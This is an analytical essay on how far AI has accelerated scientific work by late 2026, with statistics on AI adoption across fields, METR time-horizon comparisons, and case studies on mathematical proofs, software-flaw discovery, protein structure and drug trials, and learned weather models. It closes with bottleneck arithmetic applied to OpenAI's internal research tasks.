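Among works that report any method, AI methods appeared by 2024 in 10.7% of those in the physical sciences and engineering, 4.4% in the life sciences, 3.8% in the health sciences, and 2.8% in the social sciences and humanities. The share grew in all 46 fields after 2005, and more than tenfold in 17 of them.

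| Field | Growth in the share using AI, 2005 to 2024 | Share in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Dentistry | 23-fold | about 3 to 4% |
| Medicine | 20-fold | about 3 to 4% |
| Arts and humanities | 12-fold | below 1% |
| Veterinary science | 6.8-fold | about 3 to 4% |
| Control and systems engineering | 2.9-fold | second highest of all fields |

The growth factors depend partly on how much each field already used AI. In arts and humanities, AI use grew 12-fold but still appeared in less than 1% of works. Control and systems engineering, the only field where AI use grew less than fourfold, had adopted AI early and so had less room to grow. Computer science had the highest share of works using AI, at 23.5%.

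After about 2015, growth became roughly exponential in every field except mathematics and, to a lesser extent, energy. Even these two grew at least fourfold over the whole period. Mathematics may be an exception partly because the study looked for AI in data collection and analysis, which proofs usually don't involve. The data also end before the mathematical results of 2026.

Over the full 19 years, the share in dentistry doubled about every four years. METR's time horizons double in months, so the use of AI in science has grown exponentially, but far more slowly than AI's capabilities. According to Stanford's *AI Index*, which Jedlička cites, AI-related publications in the natural sciences increased by more than a quarter between 2024 and 2025, to about 80,000.

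Within each field, AI methods have spread less widely than the totals suggest. In most fields, the five most common topics accounted for a share of works using AI that was about 20 percentage points higher than their share of other works. Between a third and a half of the works using AI also reported linear models, which are standard statistical tools, compared with about a quarter of works using other methods. Castro-Torres and colleagues conclude that AI's capacity to transform science is still untapped.

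Higher retraction rates are another reason not to equate the use of AI with progress. In dentistry, the predicted retraction rate was 0.92 per 1,000 works that used AI, compared with 0.44 for other works. In education, the predicted rate for works that used AI was 12.3 per 1,000. The gap was much smaller or absent in most of the physical sciences and engineering, where many researchers develop AI methods as well as use them.

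The methods appear to spread from computer science more than between other fields. Almost three quarters of the works that used AI cited at least one computer science paper, compared with fewer than 30% of other works, but the works that used AI were no more likely to cite other outside fields. Fontaine (2025) found a similar pattern within neuroscience in *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience*, where he mapped 855,691 papers from 1970 to 2020 and the citations between them. AI was especially closely tied to research on neurodegenerative diseases, and tools rarely passed from one subfield to another.

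A general method may need much adaptation before a new group of researchers can use it. In *Translating AI into scientific impact*, Tan, Chen and Bu (2026) found that papers outside computer science were generally cited more if they drew on AI research, but the benefit varied considerably between fields. Institutions with moderate AI expertise gained the most proportionally. Tan and colleagues suggest that these institutions know enough to use the methods and are still close enough to other fields to make the results useful there. Citations are a weak measure of scientific value, but this result would be hard to explain if access to the best AI were all that mattered.

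### Fields where answers are hard to check

The main objection is that progress may not carry over, because recent gains may be concentrated where data are plentiful and a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A computer can test thousands of programs in an hour, but judging a lesson plan takes a teacher's time, and two teachers may disagree. If so, models would improve quickly in programming and mathematics and much more slowly in teaching.

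METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared progress across several kinds of task. METR relied almost entirely on published results from nine benchmarks, along with measurements or estimates of how long the tasks take people. Where only a model's overall score was available, METR assumed that success falls with task length about as fast as in its own software tests, and found the time horizon that would produce that score. These estimates are noisy, especially when the horizon is much shorter or longer than the benchmark's tasks.

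| Domain | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through a screen or browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | not directly comparable | about 20 months |

METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. Its own software tests were in the middle of the fast group, so they were not an outlier. In video understanding, a video's length was only weakly related to how hard the questions were, and METR considered a time horizon inappropriate there.

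If a field's horizon is shorter than those of other fields but grows at the same rate, the problem is temporary. A 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings, or about two years at four months each. A slower growth rate matters much more. A one-minute horizon that doubles every four months grows to about 546 hours in five years, or nearly 14 working weeks. If it doubles every 20 months, it grows to eight minutes in the same time.

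Computer use has since caught up on at least one benchmark. OSWorld consists of simple tasks that take humans a median of about 112 seconds, according to Epoch AI, which reported that the best systems at the time scored a little over 40%. By the end of 2025, models had reached 72.6%, about the same as the 72.4% human success rate that METR used. The OSWorld paper had traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, so much of the lag may have come from one weakness that developers could fix.

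This answers only part of the objection, because a computer can check the result of an OSWorld task too. METR concedes more generally that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, so reinforcement learning can easily improve performance on them, and that researchers may prefer to write benchmarks for domains where they expect progress soon. METR doesn't know whether performance on real work lags behind performance on benchmarks by a constant factor or also improves more slowly.

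Driving was the only domain in the comparison that METR did not measure with a benchmark, and it showed the slowest progress. This supports the view that benchmarks make AI look more capable than it is. It doesn't fit the objection about data and checking very well, because Tesla's cars record enormous amounts of driving, and a human driver taking over is a fairly clear sign that something may have gone wrong. The need for very high reliability in rare situations probably explains more of the slow progress.

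Pretraining is a better reply to the objection because it doesn't require anyone to mark answers. A predicted word can be checked against the actual next word as easily in a legal opinion or a novel as in a program. Fields without checkable answers therefore benefit from better pretraining even if reinforcement learning does little for them. They would then advance more slowly than programming, and the weak results METR reports on tasks that need judgement are consistent with this.

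Developers can also extend reinforcement learning to more professions by paying experts to write tasks and scoring rules. Epoch AI doubts there is any limit in principle to how many tasks they could cover this way, but expects training in one field to improve neighbouring fields less if the contingent explanation is right. The cost would then depend on how many parts of a job need their own tasks. METR points out that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that the benchmarks it compared hardly test the main skills of either.

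## What has happened in mathematics, security, biology and weather forecasting

Mathematics, computer security, biology and weather forecasting have all used the same improving machine learning methods. The fields differ in how quickly people can test a result and in what must happen before it is useful.

| Field | How people test a result | Time for one test | What use then requires |
|---|---|---|---|
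| Mathematics | proof-checking software or an expert reader | hours for software, months or years for a reader | people who understand the result |
| Computer security | running the program | minutes to hours | repairing or replacing systems |
| Biology | experiments, then trials in patients | weeks to years | approval by regulators |
| Weather forecasting | comparison with the weather that follows | days | a place in the daily forecasting routine |

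### Mathematics

Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, consists of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes good models from better ones.

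The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, which left 43 problems in Tier 4. But removing seven problems that the 2025 models had failed would have raised their score only to about 6%, so the corrections probably explain little of the rise.

Until well into 2026, AI made more modest progress on open problems than on benchmark problems, whose answers are already known. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported in April that mathematicians were using AI to do in a day what would once have taken weeks or months. Some of the results were good enough for professional journals, but none was a major breakthrough. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of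 Mathematics* (2026) called such results stunning but still rated the models far below experienced academic mathematicians.

The next results concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out smooth to reach infinite speed. In September OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published related results the same day.

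Both teams relied on Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reports that OpenAI fully translated its results into Lean, and that Buckmaster held one result back because its Lean check was unfinished. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming the stronger result, that infinite speed is possible without any outside force. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, the proof depends on a numerical certificate that the two had not yet released, so outsiders could not check all of it at the time.

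On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes result. Many come with Lean proofs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. The number of manuscripts is therefore a poor measure of how many correct results the model produced, and an even worse measure of how many results are important.

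### The reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The most famous claim also came on 20 November, when Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, all have real part 1/2. These zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. If the hypothesis is true, the standard smooth estimate (the logarithmic integral) of the number of primes up to *x* is wrong by less than

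√*x* × ln *x* / (8π)

for every *x* from 2,657 upwards. There are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the formula allows an error of at most 1.1 million.

Alpöge chose the approach, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude supplied.

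Alpöge's guidance may have mattered a good deal. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an earlier attempt, in which an employee who isn't a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. That attempt failed, though Anthropic says it unintentionally produced a new partial result. The two attempts may have used different versions of Claude, so we can't tell from them how much of the later success was due to Alpöge.

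He released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes how a small part of Lean, the kernel, uses basic axioms to check that the logic has no gaps. This check can mislead people if the code proves a statement that differs subtly from the real hypothesis, or if the kernel has a bug, so mathematicians and programmers tested for both.

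| Claim | State of checking in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The statement in the code is the real Riemann hypothesis | Confirmed: experts had vetted Lean's standard version, and two independent tools found an exact match |
| Every step follows from the axioms | Confirmed by Lean's kernel and several independent checkers |
| The code adds no hidden assumptions | Confirmed by Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology |
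| A version shortened to 76,000 lines is also valid | Confirmed by software checks that Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran |
| The argument holds up when a mathematician reads it through | Not yet checked |
| The method extends to a further family of functions | Claimed by the company Axiom Math; three outside assumptions still need checking |

The first two confirmations come from a joint statement by the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces the statement. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same proof file, and two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that Sutherland's check also covered the generalised hypothesis for one family of related functions,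 the Dirichlet *L*-functions, but not for all the functions mathematicians would like to apply it to.

Together, these checks are very strong evidence that the hypothesis is true. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* points out that the proof could be wrong only if every checker had an unnoticed bug. The checks don't help mathematicians understand why the hypothesis is true, which is what most of them wanted from a proof.

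Anthropic employees used Claude to write the shorter version in five days. Volunteers had cut only about 8% by deleting unused code, and their version did not compile. IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that the final argument needed only 6.6% of the original, and that most of the rest built background theory. The new version compiles in an hour or two on an ordinary computer, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful one.

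A readable account is taking longer. Rubinstein's draft, written with the help of three AI systems, ran to 265 pages in late November and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* outlines one of the main ideas he found: constructing objects that must be divisible by a very high power and yet can't be large. (A nonzero whole number divisible by a million must be at least a million.) Two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, are largely the work of AI, and no independent person has fully reviewed them.

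The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution, but requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president told the BBC that the rules predate AI and that the institute hasn't decided what to do. Mathematicians are also examining a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI and had shared it with others months before Alpöge's announcement.

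The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has no immediate practical applications. It mainly affects mathematics itself, where many theorems that began with "if the Riemann hypothesis is true" no longer need that condition. Progress on the November results as a whole is now limited mostly by the time people need to check statements, read arguments and decide which results matter. Some claims haven't been through this process. Zvi, who writes the blog thezvi, lists an Anthropic proof that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different, but mentions no outside check.

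### Computer security

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures the length of security tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026, the institute's estimate for the period since late 2024 was a doubling every 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend, and its tasks cover only a narrow part of security work.

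Defenders use the models to find flaws in their own software. In April 2026 Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of access to Mythos Preview for finding and fixing such flaws. The number of publicly disclosed flaws has risen sharply, according to data from METR. The fourth column compares the yearly rate in 2026 with the total for 2025.

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026, with end date | Yearly rate | Share with a sign of AI involvement |
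|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 (24 June) | about 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 (5 August) | about 11 times | at least 46% |
| Firefox (browser) | 210 | 342 (4 August) | about 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | about 2.5 times | 1.3% |

AI clearly contributed much of the increase for the first two programs. For Microsoft, either most AI-assisted finds are not credited to AI or something else also changed, such as more people looking for flaws because they feared AI. Many of the additional flaws are minor. In cURL, 12 of the 15 finds with a sign of AI involvement had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21.

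Harm from security flaws has grown more slowly than their discovery. The security firm VulnCheck found that 45% more flaws were disclosed in the first half of 2026 than in the previous half-year, while the number that attackers were known to have used rose only 10%. Attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its disclosure, so this gap may narrow, but it could persist if defenders fix flaws before attackers use them.

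Repairs take much longer when the weakness is in the encryption itself. On 2 December 2026, the White House's cyber office, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said jointly that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that the agencies did not name the affected systems. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but expected such AI capabilities to spread widely, including to criminals.

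Two days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed a theoretical way for future quantum computers to attack the mathematics behind two American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand such machines. Experts say the attack falls far short of breaking either standard as used today, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. Anthropic said the results have no practical consequences for today's security systems, Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* reports. Experts, the agencies and the large technology firms nevertheless urged a faster move to post-quantum methods.

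Outsiders can't judge how serious the undisclosed discoveries are. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* quotes the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare as saying that he had been briefed on "a big deal" and could not yet give all the details. Zvi also put off a full assessment until the situation was clearer. The public evidence supports upgrading encryption sooner, but not the claim that AI has broken everyday encryption.

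Officials in the United States and Britain aim to finish the upgrade to new encryption by the start of 2031. A White House order of June 2026 gives US agencies until 2035, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems. Some equipment can't accept new encryption, so its owners will have to replace it.

These developments affect people who never use AI. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* lists private emails, health records and financial information among the data at risk. Spies can copy encrypted data now and wait until they have the means to read it. If a hospital sends a record in 2030 under the old encryption and the contents must stay private for 20 years, that encryption has to hold until 2050. Upgrading later won't protect a copy that has already been stolen, and the patient has no say in when the hospital upgrades.

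### Biology

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years of work. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested computer predictions against shapes that laboratories have found but not yet published. Its main score runs from 0 to 100 and measures roughly what percentage of the amino acids a prediction puts close to the right place. On the hardest proteins, the best median score was around 40 or lower for about a decade. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and its second version reached 87 in 2020.

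Biologists adopted AlphaFold quickly. In 2022 Google DeepMind and its partners expanded their free database to more than 200 million predicted protein structures, about a thousand times as many as laboratories had determined in half a century. By October 2024, more than two million people in 190 countries had used AlphaFold, according to that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry announcement. A biologist can look up a prediction in seconds and use it to plan an experiment.

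Researchers still need experiments to determine protein structures, even with AlphaFold 2's predictions. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (Terwilliger et al., 2023) compared the predictions with experimental data and found that even parts predicted with very high confidence were sometimes wrong. AlphaFold 2 also doesn't account for drugs or other small molecules that attach to a protein and can change its shape. It has therefore saved a great deal of work on one step of biological research, but much less on the others.

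For a new medicine, the slowest step is usually testing in people, and better computers can't shorten a trial that measures whether patients survive for five years. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors*, an industry study of the decade to 2020, found that a successful drug took 10.5 years on average from the first human trial to American approval, and that only 7.9% of the drugs that entered trials were approved. If finding a candidate takes another five years and AI reduces this to one, that step becomes five times faster, but the total falls only from 15.5 years to 11.5, or by about a quarter.

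Choosing better drug candidates could make a larger difference. If the success rate doubled, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, though none would arrive sooner. The early evidence is mixed. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed the first phase, which mainly tests safety, well above the usual rate. About 40% passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works. That is close to the historical average, but it is based on a small number of drugs.

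*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes one careful test of how chatbots affect laboratory work, a randomised trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. This effect matters for safety because models do well on written biology tests and might help an untrained person do something dangerous. Half of the participants could use leading AI models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks like those researchers carry out when they work with viruses.

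The trial found no statistically significant gain from AI. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the main series of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was significant either. The researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

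That interval includes both a modest handicap and a large benefit. So few people finished that even ten successes against five would not have been statistically significant. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence that they gave no help at all. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, which are much more capable. Practical skill, such as keeping cells alive for weeks, may still be harder to get from a chatbot than written knowledge.

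Robots could partly ease this limit. Jedlička describes "self-driving" laboratories, where AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. These laboratories could run more experiments at once and continue overnight, but the cells would not grow any faster.

### Weather forecasting

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes and uses the laws of physics to calculate what happens in each one over the next few minutes. It repeats the calculation until it reaches the end of the forecast. A learned model uses patterns in past weather instead of calculating the physics. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, for example, learned from 39 years of weather data. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours from now. Each prediction becomes input for the next, so 40 repetitions give a ten-day forecast.

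*Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) compared GraphCast, a machine-learning model, with the leading physical model, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and time ahead. It made a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip. A year later, Google DeepMind's GenCast, which produces a range of possible forecasts with probabilities, beat ECMWF's equivalent physical system on 97% of 1,320 such combinations.

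Learned weather models improved very fast for the field, going from crude experiments in 2018 to beating the best physical model in about five years. Physical models had improved steadily since about 1980 by roughly one day per decade, meaning that a five-day forecast became as good as a four-day forecast had been ten years earlier.

Forecasting centres soon began using learned models routinely. ECMWF started running its own alongside its physical model in February 2025 and added a version that gives probabilities in July. ECMWF reported gains of up to 20% on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and said each forecast used about a thousand times less energy. In December 2025 the US weather agency introduced a model based on GraphCast that needs 0.3% of the computing power of its physical counterpart. It predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones better than the physical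 model does, but is worse at predicting their strength.

Forecasters could adopt the new models quickly because they already had decades of consistent data, a standard way to score forecasts, and a daily routine that could include a new forecast without much reorganisation. They could also run the new and existing models side by side and see within days which had been right. The improvement in accuracy is therefore well established, but it is much harder to measure how many lives or how much money the better forecasts save.

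Learned weather models are weakest on events unlike those in the past. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), Zhang and colleagues found that ECMWF's physical model was more accurate than several leading learned models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind, which are often the events where accurate forecasts matter most. The learned models tended to underestimate how far an event would exceed the old record.

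Some learned models also blur their forecasts, because training rewards a low average error. If a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, a model can keep its average error low by predicting a half-strength storm in both. GenCast and similar models reduce this problem by producing many separate forecasts. Learned models also still depend on physical models, which helped reconstruct the past weather in their training data and usually supply the starting point for each new forecast.

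The atmosphere also limits forecasts, because small errors in the starting data grow. If these errors doubled every two days, halving them would make the forecast useful for only two more days, and gaining eight days would require cutting them to a sixteenth. In this simple case, exponentially better data would extend forecasts only linearly, however good the model was.

### METR's test for faster discovery

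Examples like these can't show whether the total rate of discovery has risen, since people announce successes and rarely report failures. Cunningham and Rush of METR therefore collected long public records from security, mathematics and algorithms for the August 2026 note that includes the data on software flaws. They looked for a change in slope around January 2026, whether or not anyone had credited AI. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

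Researchers found that the discovery of software flaws has accelerated sharply, and that progress in mathematics has probably accelerated too, though this is hard to measure. They found no clear acceleration in the optimisation of algorithms.

In mathematics, Ben Green's well-known list of 100 open problems had 13 dated solutions from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. In about the first seven months of 2026, researchers reported resolving two more problems and half of a third, and AI contributed to one of the two and to the half. At the old rate, the chance of three or more in that time would have been roughly one in eight, so this is only weak evidence of a change. AI also helped to settle the Jacobian conjecture, which is on Stephen Smale's list of 18 problems. None of the solutions on a list of 78 problems in computational geometry came from AI.

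Solutions to the many problems Paul Erdős left behind seem to be coming faster, but their dates are unreliable and part of the increase came in 2024, for reasons METR can't explain. The number of papers is an even weaker measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the main preprint server almost doubled, from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. In June, *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) examined papers from many fields on the same server. It found no increase in the number of figures, tables or theorems per paper and no fall in errors in mathematical theorems since 2022. Output per author had grown, but mostly because papers had more co-authors.

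METR's note predates the September and November results, so its assessment of mathematics is out of date. It counted only one of the Clay Institute's seven prize problems as solved, with a proof from 2002 to 2003. The Riemann proof and the stronger Navier–Stokes result would bring the total to three if mathematicians accept both.

The optimisation records are the most surprising. A computer can score an attempt at any of these problems except the matrix exponent, so if checkable answers were enough for rapid progress, most of the records should have started improving faster.

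| Problem | Public record up to August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chess engine Stockfish | about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no speed-up |
| Gurobi, a program for planning and scheduling problems | gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in four yearly releases |
| MIPLIB, a library of such problems | largest waves of improvement in 2019 and 2020 |
| Training a small language model quickly (nanoGPT) | five contributions from AI, a small share of total progress |
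| Training an image classifier quickly (CIFAR-10) | latest accepted record from an AI system, about 23% faster |
| Compressing a fixed text | no new record since October 2023 |
| Exponent for multiplying large matrices | fell by 0.0024 after 2010, always through human proofs |

METR finds this somewhat puzzling, because one research team reported in January that a simple model beat the best known result on all five optimisation problems it tried. METR suggests that people may have spent far more on using AI to find software flaws than on these problems, or that models may be better suited to one kind of search than the other. Records in some fields may also be too poor to show a change.

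Secrecy is another possible explanation, since AI companies have good reason to keep better training algorithms to themselves. If METR's later assessment of Anthropic is right, much of the acceleration in algorithms doesn't appear in public records. Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for the chess engine, because its developers publish every change and a third party tests each version on the same machine.

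## What stands between capability and broad effects

In mathematics, security, biology and weather forecasting, better models sped up some steps, but others, such as reading proofs and replacing old equipment, stayed about as slow as before. How much AI speeds up a whole job depends on what share of it AI can do and how quickly people rearrange the rest.

### How slow steps limit a faster process

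A bottleneck is a step that nobody speeds up and that therefore limits the speed of the whole process. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl used this idea to argue that extra processors would help a computer less than people hoped, because some calculations have to wait for others. Suppose a tool does a share *s* of a job *k* times as fast. If the job used to take one day, that share now takes *s*/*k* of a day and the rest still takes 1 − *s*. The whole job goes faster by a factor of

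1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

If AI does 60% of a job ten times as fast, the job takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of the old time, so it goes about 2.2 times as fast. Faster AI would hardly help, because even if that 60% took no time, the other 40% would limit the speedup to a factor of 2.5.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
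| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Effects can therefore stay small for a long time and then rise quickly. Suppose AI takes over another tenth of a job every year and does that part instantly. The job gets done twice as fast after five years, five times as fast after eight, and ten times as fast after nine. The ninth year adds more speed than the previous eight combined, although technical progress was the same each year. Someone who had measured only the first few years would have had little reason to expect this.

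But small effects don't mean that large ones are coming. The share could stop rising at 60% because the remaining steps consist of waiting for cells to grow or for a regulator to decide, and then the gain would never exceed 2.5-fold. The same formula applied in the earlier example of Anthropic's staff, whose twelvefold productivity gains were compatible with models improving only about twice as fast.

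The value of *k* depends on reliability as well as speed. Suppose a person checks every result, which takes a fraction *c* of the time the task used to take, and redoes the failures by hand. If the AI succeeds with probability *p* and its own running time doesn't matter, the person spends *c* + (1 − *p*) of the old time, so

*k* = 1 / (*c* + 1 − *p*).

If checking a tool's output takes a tenth of the time the work used to take, a success rate of 46% makes the work 1.6 times as fast. A rate of 80% makes it 3.3 times as fast, and 95% makes it 6.7 times as fast. Weak tools can slow people down if checking takes longer. With a success rate of 23% and checks that take a quarter of the original time, the work takes 2% longer than before. Epoch AI points out that real tasks often require success rates of 95% or higher. By this calculation, much of the benefit arrives only near that level, and only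 if the checks catch the failures.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published some of the most detailed measurements of AI on real work. In its November report, the overall success rates roughly doubled between March and October, but success varied widely by kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Some rows are broader than others and may overlap.

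| Kind of work | Tasks that agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

Under Amdahl's formula, further gains depend mostly on the tasks in the bottom rows, because an agent that already monitors training well can't save much more time on monitoring. In its September report, OpenAI expected the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. It said compute might also become a tighter limit.

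OpenAI's use of agents grew far faster than its measured progress. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays a day in October, 11 times as much as in May. Meanwhile, OpenAI's version of the Epoch index rose at close to the industry's usual pace. Most of the extra agent time has evidently not produced proportionally faster improvement, though agent hours are only an input and shouldn't be expected to raise progress by the same factor. Some of the work may also not show results until later models.

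OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If output is proportional to team size, 60% of a team with agents produces as much as the full team without them, so the agents make each person about 1/0.6, or 1.7 times, as productive. If there are diminishing returns to team size, the figure would be lower. The question was hypothetical, but the answers imply a much smaller gain than the informal polls at Anthropic.

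People still supply most of the main ideas. Pretraining researchers credited humans with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. One researcher quoted by Infobae had no confidence that humans will keep their advantage in ideas for long. Others complained that agents lack research taste and produce low-quality work that needs close review before anyone builds on it.

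### Hours or minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam takes the same data as evidence that popular charts of AI progress are badly wrong. By Naam's account, AI at OpenAI completes 16-minute tasks with 80% reliability, while estimates based on benchmarks put the length at about nine hours, 33 times as long. At Google, the corresponding figures are 9 minutes and about six hours, 41 times as long.

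The 16-minute figure is higher than the one OpenAI's raw data give because Naam raised the success rates. He did this to allow for attempts that failed because a researcher asked for something ambiguous or impossible, or because a tool the agent relied on broke. He says his overall conclusions hardly depend on how he makes the adjustment. It makes his argument more cautious, since it narrows the gap he is criticising.

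A rough calculation shows why the same data can support very different impressions. METR's logistic curve has two unknowns, and OpenAI published success rates for tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours. If each rate is assigned to the geometric mean of its range (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), the two points determine the curve for each month.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
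| March 2026 | about 50 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | about 2 hours 15 minutes | about 16 minutes |

On this estimate, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, close to the trend on METR's own tasks. The 80% horizon grew by less than a third. Both sides could then be right about the period, with agents becoming much more useful for long tasks that somebody checks, while the tasks people could hand over with little checking hardly got longer.

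The 80% column is much less certain because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than the ones the curve is based on. Its close match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since the calculation omits his adjustment. Changes in which tasks researchers delegate could also distort both columns. The figures understate progress if researchers gave agents harder problems of the same length, and overstate it if they learned which problems agents handle well.

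Several known differences between METR's tests and OpenAI's work could account for much of the gap in task length. People who already know a project have up to a tenfold advantage, and allowing for the full tenfold would cut a 33-fold gap to 3.3, or less than two doublings. The errors in human times that ErnestScribbler examined could account for most of the rest. Horizons also differ widely between kinds of work. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes.

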